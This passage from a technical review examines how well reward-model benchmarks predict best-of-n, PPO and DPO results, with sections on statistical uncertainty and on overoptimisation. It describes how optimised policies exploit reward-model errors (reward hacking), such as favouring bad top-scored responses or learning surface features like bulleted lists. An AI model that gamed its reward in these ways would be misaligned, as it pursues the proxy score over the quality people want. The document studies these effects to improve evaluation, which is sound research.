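| Zhou and colleagues | Public scalar reward models | Best-of-5 | Three standard tests |

### Best-of-n is easier to predict than PPO

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* reports the most controlled experiment. Wen and colleagues made ten copies of a set of about 105,000 preference pairs, flipped a different share of the labels in each copy, and trained a reward model on each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 combinations.

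They measured pairwise accuracy on RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts. They used the same prompts for best-of-n, with 1,280 responses each, and for PPO without a KL penalty. The result of each run is the share of the possible gain in gold reward that the policy achieved:

( J(π) − J(π₀) ) / ( J(π*) − J(π₀) )

Here J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the initial policy, π is the policy optimised with the imperfect reward model, and π* is the policy optimised in the same way with the gold reward. For best-of-5 in the running example, the initial policy averages 5.6 and the best choice scores 9. M1 and M3 achieve the whole gain. M2 achieves (7 − 5.6) / (9 − 5.6) = 0.41 of it, and M4 gets −1.06 because its choice is much worse than an average response.

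The correlations between accuracy and this share were:

| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The last column gives the reciprocal rank, among the nine policies, of the policy produced with the most accurate reward model. Picking a policy at random would give 0.31 on average.

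Accuracy accounts for about 57% of the variation in the best-of-n results and 41% in the PPO results, based on the squared Pearson coefficients. Reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies, although the paper derives a single degree of overoptimisation for each accuracy by assuming that errors are purely random.

Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO is harder to predict because it moves the policy further and is less stable. A second set of PPO runs, with the same ten reward models and several KL penalties, supports this. A penalty of 0.05 raised the Spearman correlation from 0.48 to 0.67, presumably by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy.

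These runs also show how much PPO results can vary. With no penalty, the set-up was nominally the same as in the main experiment, but the Spearman correlation was 0.48 instead of 0.61.

Malik and colleagues found a larger difference between the two uses. Their benchmark's correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results comes from responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak policy they chose deliberately. When they tried stronger policies, too many of the 16 responses were correct for the reward model's choice to matter much. The correlation therefore applies to a policy whose responses vary a lot in quality.

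They then trained the same policy using PPO with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the policy's lineage and similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
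| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the worst reward models. But among the nine in the first row, a difference of 19 points on the benchmark barely affected the policy after PPO. The best of the nine resulting policies came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. The highest-scoring one, at 72.9, raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, while a reward model that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Tulu and Llama Instruct were trained from the same base model, so the mismatch comes from their later training. Lowering the KL penalty didn't eliminate the difference. The experiment doesn't show why lineage matters so much, but one possible cause is low reward variance on this policy's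 responses.

The flat results in the first row also depend on how the researchers reported them. For each reward model, they tried several training settings and kept the best checkpoint from any point in the run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still be reported at its peak score. The results therefore reflect the best performance each reward model can produce more than what happens when training runs too long.

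### Which test responses and prompts predict best?

Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that reward models should be tested on responses from the policy to be trained. Wen and colleagues tested this idea by measuring accuracy on responses from four language models, one of which was the policy itself, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy on each model's responses and the final results.

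| Source of the test responses | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mixture | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the policy) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.70 | 0.53 |

On-policy responses gave the lowest correlation for best-of-n and the highest for PPO. For PPO, the correlation was only 0.04 higher than with the original mixture, about as much as the result varied when the researchers drew new responses.

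This doesn't necessarily contradict Razin and colleagues. Wen and colleagues' ten reward models differ only in how noisy their training labels were, so those that do well on one model's responses probably do well on another's too. Razin and colleagues compared reward models that gained accuracy on the policy's own responses and lost it on other models' responses, so the choice of test responses matters much more there.

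The quality of the paired responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sorted many responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs matched a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. The researchers attribute the PPO result to the policy being pushed into the region of high gold reward, where the reward model has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

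The reason middling pairs should work best for best-of-n is less clear. With 1,280 samples, the selected response is usually close to the top of the reward model's ranking. But the responses that an imperfect reward model scores highest often have only middling gold rewards, so comparisons in that range may still reveal its mistakes.

How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the choice of prompts. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results in mathematics, while accuracy on the other four categories had correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. For PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15. PPO trains a single policy on all the prompts, so a reward model's error in one category can affect the policy's responses in another, whereas best-of-n handles each prompt separately.

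Malik and colleagues likewise found that the mathematics part of their benchmark predicted best-of-16 results in mathematics and programming especially well. The Factuality part had the highest correlation with the average over all seven tasks. They suggest that being able to spot false statements helps with many kinds of task.

New prompts of the same general type can also weaken the prediction. GPT-4o rephrased some of Wen and colleagues' test prompts or replaced them with related ones. As the share of rephrased prompts grew, accuracy became steadily less predictive of PPO results, though the effect was smaller for best-of-n.

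### A test with human votes

In both of the PPO experiments above, software measured the results. Frick and colleagues instead asked people to compare the trained policies. For each of 8,000 prompts, the researchers drew 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had each reward model score all 16. The response a model scored highest became the chosen one in a training pair, and a response from a random place in that model's ranking became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's pairs.

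The next table shows how the nine reward models did on three metrics, alongside the scores their policies earned from the votes. The bottom row gives each metric's Pearson correlation with those scores, calculated from the published figures.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Agreement with voters' ranking of 20 language models (Spearman) | Accuracy on mathematics answers | Policy's score from votes |
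|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 79% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 71% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 73% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 68% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 71% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 70% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 63% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 70% | 1173 |
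| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 65% | 1172 |
| Correlation with votes | 0.71 | −0.05 | 0.75 | |

The scores work like chess ratings, so the 44-point gap between the top and bottom policies means the top one would win about 56% of votes between them. The policy scored 1178 before training, and training with four of the nine reward models left it with a slightly lower score, although each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

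Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B shows why agreeing with voters on how to rank language models predicted policy quality so poorly. It ranked the 20 models almost exactly as the voters did, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs and produced one of the weakest policies. DPO trains on comparisons between individual responses, and this reward model often got those comparisons wrong.

Frick and colleagues conclude that pairwise accuracy on human preferences is the best predictor, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. In the table, accuracy on mathematics answers predicts just as well, and they name mathematics as the most predictive of their five correctness tests.

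They found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did. They put the accuracies for six kinds of prompt, such as programming and instruction following, on a common scale and took a low quantile of the six for each reward model. Using this quantile instead of the mean raised the correlation to 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training, even if the reward model does well in the others.

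### Do lists predict better than pairs?

Frick and colleagues favour accuracy on pairs, but Zhou and colleagues report that lists of several responses generally predict downstream performance better. These findings seem to conflict, though neither group cleanly compared pairs with lists.

Zhou and colleagues had each scalar reward model pick the best of five responses, written either by one language model or by five different ones. They scored the selected responses on two tests of general ability and one of safety, ranked the reward models by those scores, and correlated this ranking with the rankings from their pairs and lists.

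The pairs and lists give almost the same ranking of the eight scalar reward models on their leaderboard. For helpfulness, the only difference is that Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B-Reward, with pairwise scores of 78.1% and 78.2%, swap places. For harmlessness, InternLM2-7B-Reward swaps with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and those two are less than a point apart in both formats.

If the validation used these eight, the entire advantage of lists over pairs depends on such swaps. Swapping two neighbours among eight changes a Spearman coefficient by at most 0.17, and small random errors in the scores could easily have caused either swap. The larger disagreements between pairs and lists on this benchmark involve judge models, which the validation left out.

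Wen and colleagues provide a better test, because they calculated several metrics from the same five responses to each prompt. The Spearman correlations with the final results were:

| Metric | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Gain from picking the best of five | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Kendall | 0.665 | 0.686 |
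| Pearson | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| NDCG | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Chatterjee's ξ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Using five responses instead of two helps a little, but which metric is computed from them hardly matters. Picking the best of five is 0.010 ahead of accuracy on all ten pairs for best-of-n and 0.001 behind for PPO. These differences are within the noise. Kendall's coefficient carries the same information as accuracy on all pairs, so without ties the two should predict equally well, but here they differ by 0.009 and 0.015.

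Chatterjee's ξ comes out slightly ahead, but it is an odd way to judge a reward model. It puts the responses in order of gold reward and adds up how far the reward model's ranks jump from one response to the next:

ξ = 1 − 3 · Σ | Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ | / (N² − 1)

With five responses, M1 gets 0.5, the highest possible value. A reward model that ranked all five in reverse order would also get 0.5, because the jumps would be equally small. This doesn't matter when every reward model is better than chance, as was probably the case here, but it would be a serious flaw in a general benchmark.

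Calibration error was by far the weakest predictor. This is direct evidence that good calibration alone doesn't identify which reward models produce better policies, at least when the reward models differ mainly in label noise.

Extra responses also take more work to label. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then held the number of comparisons fixed instead, using simulated annotators who sort responses by comparing two at a time and sometimes make mistakes. More responses per prompt still helped to predict best-of-n results, with quickly diminishing returns, but gave no significant advantage for PPO.

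Sorting five responses to one prompt takes about seven comparisons and puts ten pairs in order. The same seven comparisons could instead label one pair on each of seven prompts. Sorting gives three more ordered pairs, but all ten come from one prompt and reuse the same five responses, which helps explain why longer lists bring only a modest benefit.

Frick and colleagues' correctness data show a similar pattern. The area under the ROC curve and plain accuracy predicted the votes better than the three numbers taken from the best-of-k curve did, possibly just because they had less random error. For a prompt with 16 correct responses out of 32, the ROC area uses 256 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, while the end score of the best-of-k curve depends on a single choice.

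The use of DPO is not an obvious reason for pairwise metrics to predict better. In Frick and colleagues' set-up, the chosen response in every training pair is the one the reward model scored highest out of 16, which should, if anything, help metrics that test the top choice. They do note that numbers from the best-of-k curve might matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation.

A more likely reason is that the preference pairs resembled the final test. The benchmark votes, the votes on the trained policies, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts all came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that scores responses much as Arena voters do would do well on both. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final votes for style, the preference metrics predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness metrics predicted them as well as before. This suggests that style preferences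 common to both sets of votes explain part of the original correlation.

The difference between natural and curated responses could also contribute. Frick and colleagues used responses as the language models wrote them, while Zhou and colleagues selected theirs to form pairs and lists. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, RewardBench's curated pairs predicted best-of-n results better than fresh samples from any single model did, so natural responses don't seem to be better predictors in general.

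### How much can nine reward models show?

A correlation calculated from a few reward models can be far from the value that a larger sample would give. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's method, which first converts the correlation r to

z = ½ · ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

If z is the Fisher transform of the correlation r, its 95% confidence interval is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of reward models. Converting both ends back gives the interval for r. Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models, so z is 1.02 and the margin of error is 0.80. The interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which corresponds to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95.

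| Correlation | Reward models | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues, reported figure | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Frick and colleagues, agreement about whole models | 9 | −0.05 | −0.69 to 0.63 |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, best-of-n (Spearman) | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |

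The first two intervals overlap a lot. Even the claim that accuracy on pairs is a better predictor than agreement about whole language models is less certain than the correlations of 0.71 and −0.05 suggest. Williams's test, a standard way to compare two correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the two metrics were equally good predictors, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

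The main problem is that there were only nine reward models. In the table of votes, removing the two Athene models lowers the correlation for accuracy from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of the benchmark's authors also worked on Athene, which is another reason to repeat the study independently with other reward models. More votes would not help much, because the margin of error on each policy's score is small compared with the differences between policies. Correcting for it would raise a correlation by only about 4%.

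Frick and colleagues also compare many metrics on the same few reward models, plotting 25 correlations for the correctness data and 49 for human preferences. With nine reward models, a useless metric would reach a correlation of 0.77 about once in 130 tries. If all 74 metrics were useless and independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did so. The real chance is lower, because the metrics overlap and accuracy was an obvious candidate from the start. Even so, the best of so many correlations is likely to be too high, as is the 0.80 they got by trying different quantiles.

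The intervals in the table assume that the reward models are independent, and often they aren't. Many of Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models probably belong to the series of about 120 that they trained from a few base models and two datasets. Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations all reuse the same ten reward models. Their error margins come from drawing new test responses, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few reward models.

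Bringing the lower confidence limit for a correlation of 0.77 to within 0.1 of the estimate would take about 90 reward models. Malik and colleagues report 768 GPU-hours for each PPO run, so training one policy per reward model would take about 69,000 GPU-hours, more than the 55,000 their whole project used. The compute required explains why the largest study of this kind used best-of-n.

### Why correlations shrink among good reward models

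A benchmark can correlate strongly with downstream performance across all reward models and still be little help in choosing among the best. Statisticians call this range restriction. When reward models have similar benchmark scores, the differences in score can explain little of the variation in downstream performance, while all the other causes of that variation remain.

If the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter everywhere, the correlation in a narrower group is

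r′ = r · u / √( 1 − r² + r² · u² )

where r is the correlation in the full group and u is the narrower group's standard deviation in benchmark score, as a fraction of the full group's. Starting from 0.87, the correlation falls to 0.66 when the standard deviation is half as large, to 0.40 when it is a quarter as large, and to 0.17 when it is a tenth as large. A developer choosing among the top few entries on a leaderboard is usually in one of the last two situations.

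Malik and colleagues published the full results for the 17 reward models they used in PPO, so it's possible to see what happens as the range narrows:

| Reward models included | Benchmark score and best-of-16 | Benchmark score and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All except the one that scored 6.1 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| The nine that share the policy's lineage and prompts | 0.72 | −0.26 |

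Removing one very bad reward model, which had made the policy 16 points worse, lowers the correlation with PPO from 0.72 to 0.21. The correlation with best-of-16 hardly changes and stays fairly high.

The nine reward models have about a third of the full group's spread in benchmark scores. This narrower range alone would reduce the correlations for all 17 to about 0.6 for best-of-16 and 0.3 for PPO. The actual correlation for PPO is −0.26, but the interval for nine reward models runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so this doesn't show that better scores lead to worse policies. The levelling off described earlier probably lowers the correlation further, since the nine policies finished within 1.2 points of each other.

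Wen and colleagues also trained ten reward models on increasingly large portions of their data, and a second group starting from language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The correlation between accuracy and best-of-n results was much lower in the first group than in the second. The researchers think this may be because the models in the first group were so similar to each other.

Frick and colleagues picked their nine reward models from the high scorers on RewardBench because strong models would be the hardest to tell apart. Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Since all nine scored high, the negative correlation doesn't show that RewardBench would fail to separate good reward models from bad ones.

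A reward model's best-of-n results, like its benchmark score, may not predict its PPO results. Across Malik and colleagues' nine reward models, the correlation between best-of-16 and PPO results was −0.11. Zhou and colleagues validated their benchmark only with best-of-n, which they chose because reinforcement learning is slow and unstable, so their correlations may not hold for a trained policy.

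## Which ranking errors do harm under optimisation, and can a metric detect them beforehand?

Pairwise accuracy gives every misordered pair the same weight, but some errors ruin the result of optimisation and others make no difference. The question comes from the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues, described in the first section. They trained each small reward model on up to 90,000 pairs that the larger gold model had labelled. Coste and colleagues explain that the reward models are deliberately smaller so that they can't fully reproduce the gold model's preferences, just as a real reward model can't fully reproduce human ones.

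Gao and colleagues then optimised a policy against each small reward model and tracked both scores. The small model's score generally kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The curve rises faster with a larger α and falls earlier with a larger β. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory, but they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to that point.

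For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold curves peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, so the fitted curves all give the same gold gain at a KL of 1 nat, where log d is 0, and diverge as KL increases. A short training run may not be enough to tell which reward model will fail later.

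### When accuracy determines the whole curve

The simplest imperfect reward model adds random noise to the gold score:

r = g + z

Suppose that for each prompt, the gold score g is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise z is independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The correlation between r and g is then ρ = 1/√(1 + s²). By the conversion given earlier, a pairwise accuracy of 75% means a ρ of 0.71, so s is 1 and the noise varies as much as the gold score.

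The expected gold score of a response with score r is

E[ g | r ] = r / (1 + s²) = ρ² · r

At 75% accuracy, half of a response's lead over the average is real and half is luck.

Let m be the average of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1/ρ, so the response that best-of-n chooses has an average score of m/ρ and an average gold score of ρ² · m/ρ, or ρ · m. For 16 samples m is 1.77, so this reward model gains 1.25 gold standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a perfect chooser. It needs about 100 samples to gain as much as a perfect chooser does with 16.

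Reinforcement learning gives an equally simple result. With normal scores, the optimal policy given earlier raises the average gold score by 1/λ at a KL of (1 + s²)/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

gain = √2 · ρ · d

This is Gao and colleagues' formula with α = √2 · ρ and β = 0. In this model, accuracy determines ρ, which determines the whole curve for both uses. The gold reward rises more slowly than it would with a perfect reward model, but it never falls.

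The measured curves do fall, so at least some of the real errors must be of another kind. Gao and colleagues discuss them using a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate, the law being that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Selecting for random noise is the "regressional" kind, which they associate with α. They attribute β mostly to the "extremal" kind, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but optimisation could produce answers so long that this no longer holds.

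### Equal accuracy, opposite results

A few errors in the wrong place are enough to break the normal model. Take the reward model with 75% accuracy and add one of two faults:

- **Bad responses at the top.** One response in 500 is very bad, with a gold score of −3, but gets a higher score than all the ordinary responses.
- **Good responses at the bottom.** One response in 500 is excellent, with a gold score of 3, but gets a lower score than all the ordinary responses.

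Each fault affects about 0.4% of pairs and lowers accuracy from 75% to 74.7%. On a test of 2,000 pairs, the standard error would be about 1 point, so neither fault would show. The average gold score of the best-of-n choice is:

| n | Perfect chooser | Normal noise only | Bad responses at the top | Good responses at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
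| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.91 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −2.29 | 2.29 |

If the reward model ranks bad responses at the top, the gold score peaks and then falls far below the policy's average as n grows, because a sample of 1,000 responses contains at least one of these bad ones 86% of the time. Best-of-n misses some excellent answers when the reward model ranks good responses at the bottom, but the average gold score hardly drops.

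The errors don't need to come from a separate group of faulty responses. Gui and colleagues study the case where gold scores have an upper limit and the errors are independent of them. A very high score may belong to an excellent response with a moderate error or to a mediocre one with a larger error. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger:

| Error distribution | Density at 3 relative to 2 | Density at 11 relative to 10 | Gold score as n grows without limit |
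|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 8% | 0.003% | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 37% | 37% | Levels off above the policy's average |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 34% | 69% | Returns to the policy's average |

A worse response needs a larger error to reach the same score. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 11 is far less likely than an error of 10, so the top scores still identify good responses. If errors follow a Student's t distribution, errors that differ by 1 become almost equally likely at extreme scores, so the score no longer separates good responses from mediocre ones.

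Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they are larger for bad responses. Suppose good responses have a gold score of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, while bad ones have a gold score of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model ranks a good response above a bad one 81% of the time. But to score above 7, a good response needs an error of more than six standard deviations, while a bad one needs more than four, so a bad response is about 32,000 times as likely to score that high. With enough samples, the highest-scoring response is nearly always bad. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, best-of-n could end up worse than random choice, and one reward model that failed had a rank accuracy of 83%.

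### How often real reward models fail this way

Failures at the top of the ranking seem to be uncommon, at least with small samples. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on the five correctness tasks from Frick and colleagues' benchmark. For each of the 65 pairs of model and task, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring responses to a prompt with the share among all 32. The top four did worse in six pairs, all on the programming task MBPP+. With Starling-7B, best-of-32 was 16.5 points less accurate than picking at random.

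They then used one half of the data to choose a limit on n and the other half to check whether it helped. It clearly did in nine of 130 cases. The accuracy of the top-scoring responses predicted these cases with an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, but ordinary rank accuracy reached 0.972, and the difference could be due to chance. Both measures came from the same tasks and sampled responses as the selection, so the result supports measuring accuracy on one's own task but doesn't show that a general leaderboard would catch such failures.

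A controlled experiment shows what the top of the ranking can add. Gui and colleagues fixed a set of 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and changed what a Tulu 3 reward model saw alongside them:

| Input to the reward model | Rank accuracy | Accuracy of top 1%, relative to policy average | Best n | Fall from best n to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct question | 74.1% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
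| Another problem's question | 61.3% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 point, not significant |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points, significant |

The last two rows differ by only 3 points in rank accuracy, but the top 1% of responses are better than average in one and worse in the other. The missing question may not be the cause, because the answer-only version also changed the chat format. Hiding the question while keeping the format caused no clear fall.

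*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly criticises comparing only the average proxy and gold rewards of a trained policy. Averages can hide disagreements between the two rewards on high-scoring responses, which affect optimisation more than other disagreements do. The paper compares the full distributions of the two rewards instead.

Evidence on whether equal accuracy means equal robustness is mixed. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of training data. Their best-of-1,000 results gave weak support for this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how they overoptimise, and Wen and colleagues' conference slides suggest that effects beyond random noise are involved. The two results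 are compatible because Gao and colleagues' reward models all learned from the same gold labels, so they may have shared many errors, and because loss, unlike accuracy, also reflects the sizes of the margins.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors in training

Unlike best-of-n, policy gradient methods such as PPO, RLOO and GRPO change the policy gradually, so errors lower in the ranking can affect the policy's path. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies reward errors by working out which responses gain probability.

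In the tabular policy described earlier, the adjustable number for each response changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its lead over the average score. Training therefore pushes down responses that score below average, and among those that score above it, common ones rise faster than rare ones. This leads to five kinds of error:

| Error | Effect on the gold reward |
|---|---|
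| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may learn to write the bad response |
| A bad response that is more common than the best one gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
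| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Can be helpful: the policy avoids stalling on it |

A small example shows how a ranking error can help. Suppose the best response has a gold score of 1 and a probability of 1%, and a mediocre one has a gold score of 0.8 and a probability of 20%. The other 79% is spread over many bad responses with gold scores of −1, so the average gold score is −0.62. If training uses the gold scores, the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the best one initially loses probability.

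Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average becomes −0.98, so the best response's number rises at a rate of 0.020 while the mediocre one's falls slightly, and the policy moves directly towards the best response.

The researchers prove that using the correct scores can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof covers one prompt, exact gradients and responses that share no features. In a real language model, learning to write a mediocre response may also make a similar but better one more likely, so the mediocre response need not be an obstacle.

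They also saw stalling when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two added instructions, where only following both counted as success. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at first, both kinds of reward usually worked. In some cases with instructions of unequal difficulty, however, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

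An error can be harmless in short training runs but damaging in best-of-n. The very bad response with a probability of 1 in 500 barely affects the first policy gradient steps, but best-of-1,000 usually selects it. Rarity offers less protection in long training runs. In the theorem about rare responses, the probability below which a response is guaranteed to be safe shrinks exponentially with training time. With little or no KL penalty, a response with a high enough score can eventually dominate, however rare it was at first.

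### Harm-aware accuracy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* turns part of this classification into a metric. Harm-aware accuracy counts a test item as correct if

highest score of the rejected responses < max( score of the chosen response, V )

where V is the reward model's average score for the policy's own responses to that prompt. Ordinary accuracy uses the same condition without V. The new metric therefore forgives an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, because training would tend to push them down anyway.

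In the running example, if the policy writes A to E equally often, V is 3 for M2, M3 and M4:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 100% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

M3 gets credit for the pair C–D because D, the worse response, scores only 2. Its two errors involving E still count because E's score of 3 equals the average, and the formula requires a score below it. If E had scored 2.9, the metric would count all three pairs as correct and M3 would get 100%. M2 and M4 get no such credit because their errors involve the top-scoring response.

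This brings M3 closer to M2 but still ranks it lower, even though M3 produced the better policy under unlimited training with a small KL penalty. Because the threshold is sharp, a tiny change in score can also change the result a lot.

Harm-aware accuracy also has a higher chance level. If the test responses resemble the policy's and the scores have a symmetric distribution, random scoring gets about 62.5% of pairs right instead of 50%. The metric can also miss a serious error. If the best response gets a very low score, training makes the policy less likely to produce it, but the item counts as correct as long as the rejected responses also score below average. Preference labels don't show whether a chosen response is excellent or merely better than the alternative, so the metric can't distinguish these cases.

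To test the metric, the researchers used RLOO to train each of four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models, with three runs per pair. ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher Spearman correlation with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually meant giving up less of the best achievable gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. The advantage generally held with RewardBench 2 as the test set, with different training prompts, with another gold reward model, and with a GPT model judging the trained policies.

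Accuracy remained a weak predictor even after this improvement. No version reached a correlation of 0.4 in the main experiment, and some correlations were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to generate didn't consistently help, which suggests that errors on rare responses weren't the main reason ordinary accuracy predicted poorly.

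### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Reading a judge model's explanations of its verdicts is another way to look for harmful errors. Suppose someone writes that a presentation went badly, and the judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply contains a bulleted list. The verdict raises the judge's accuracy, but a policy trained with this judge could learn to write more lists instead of more sympathetic replies.

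*R-Align* measures this with a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right winner and gives the right reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair, using human comments where they existed, and then checked whether each judge's explanation identified the same decisive differences.

The fidelity score distinguishes between the two judges compared in the first section, where one policy improved and the other collapsed. On HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly the same accuracy (74.1% and 74.7%), but their fidelity scores were 44.5% and 30.6%. RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts.

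*R-Align* then correlated both measures with the average performance of the policies trained with each judge. The published correlations match a set of just seven judges, six of them versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, leave out the seventh, RRM-32B:

| Test set | Accuracy | Fidelity score | Accuracy without RRM-32B | Fidelity score without RRM-32B |
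|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Much of the fidelity score's advantage comes from detecting one bad judge, which is useful but is only one case. Among the other six judges, the score is still ahead on all three test sets, but by smaller margins.

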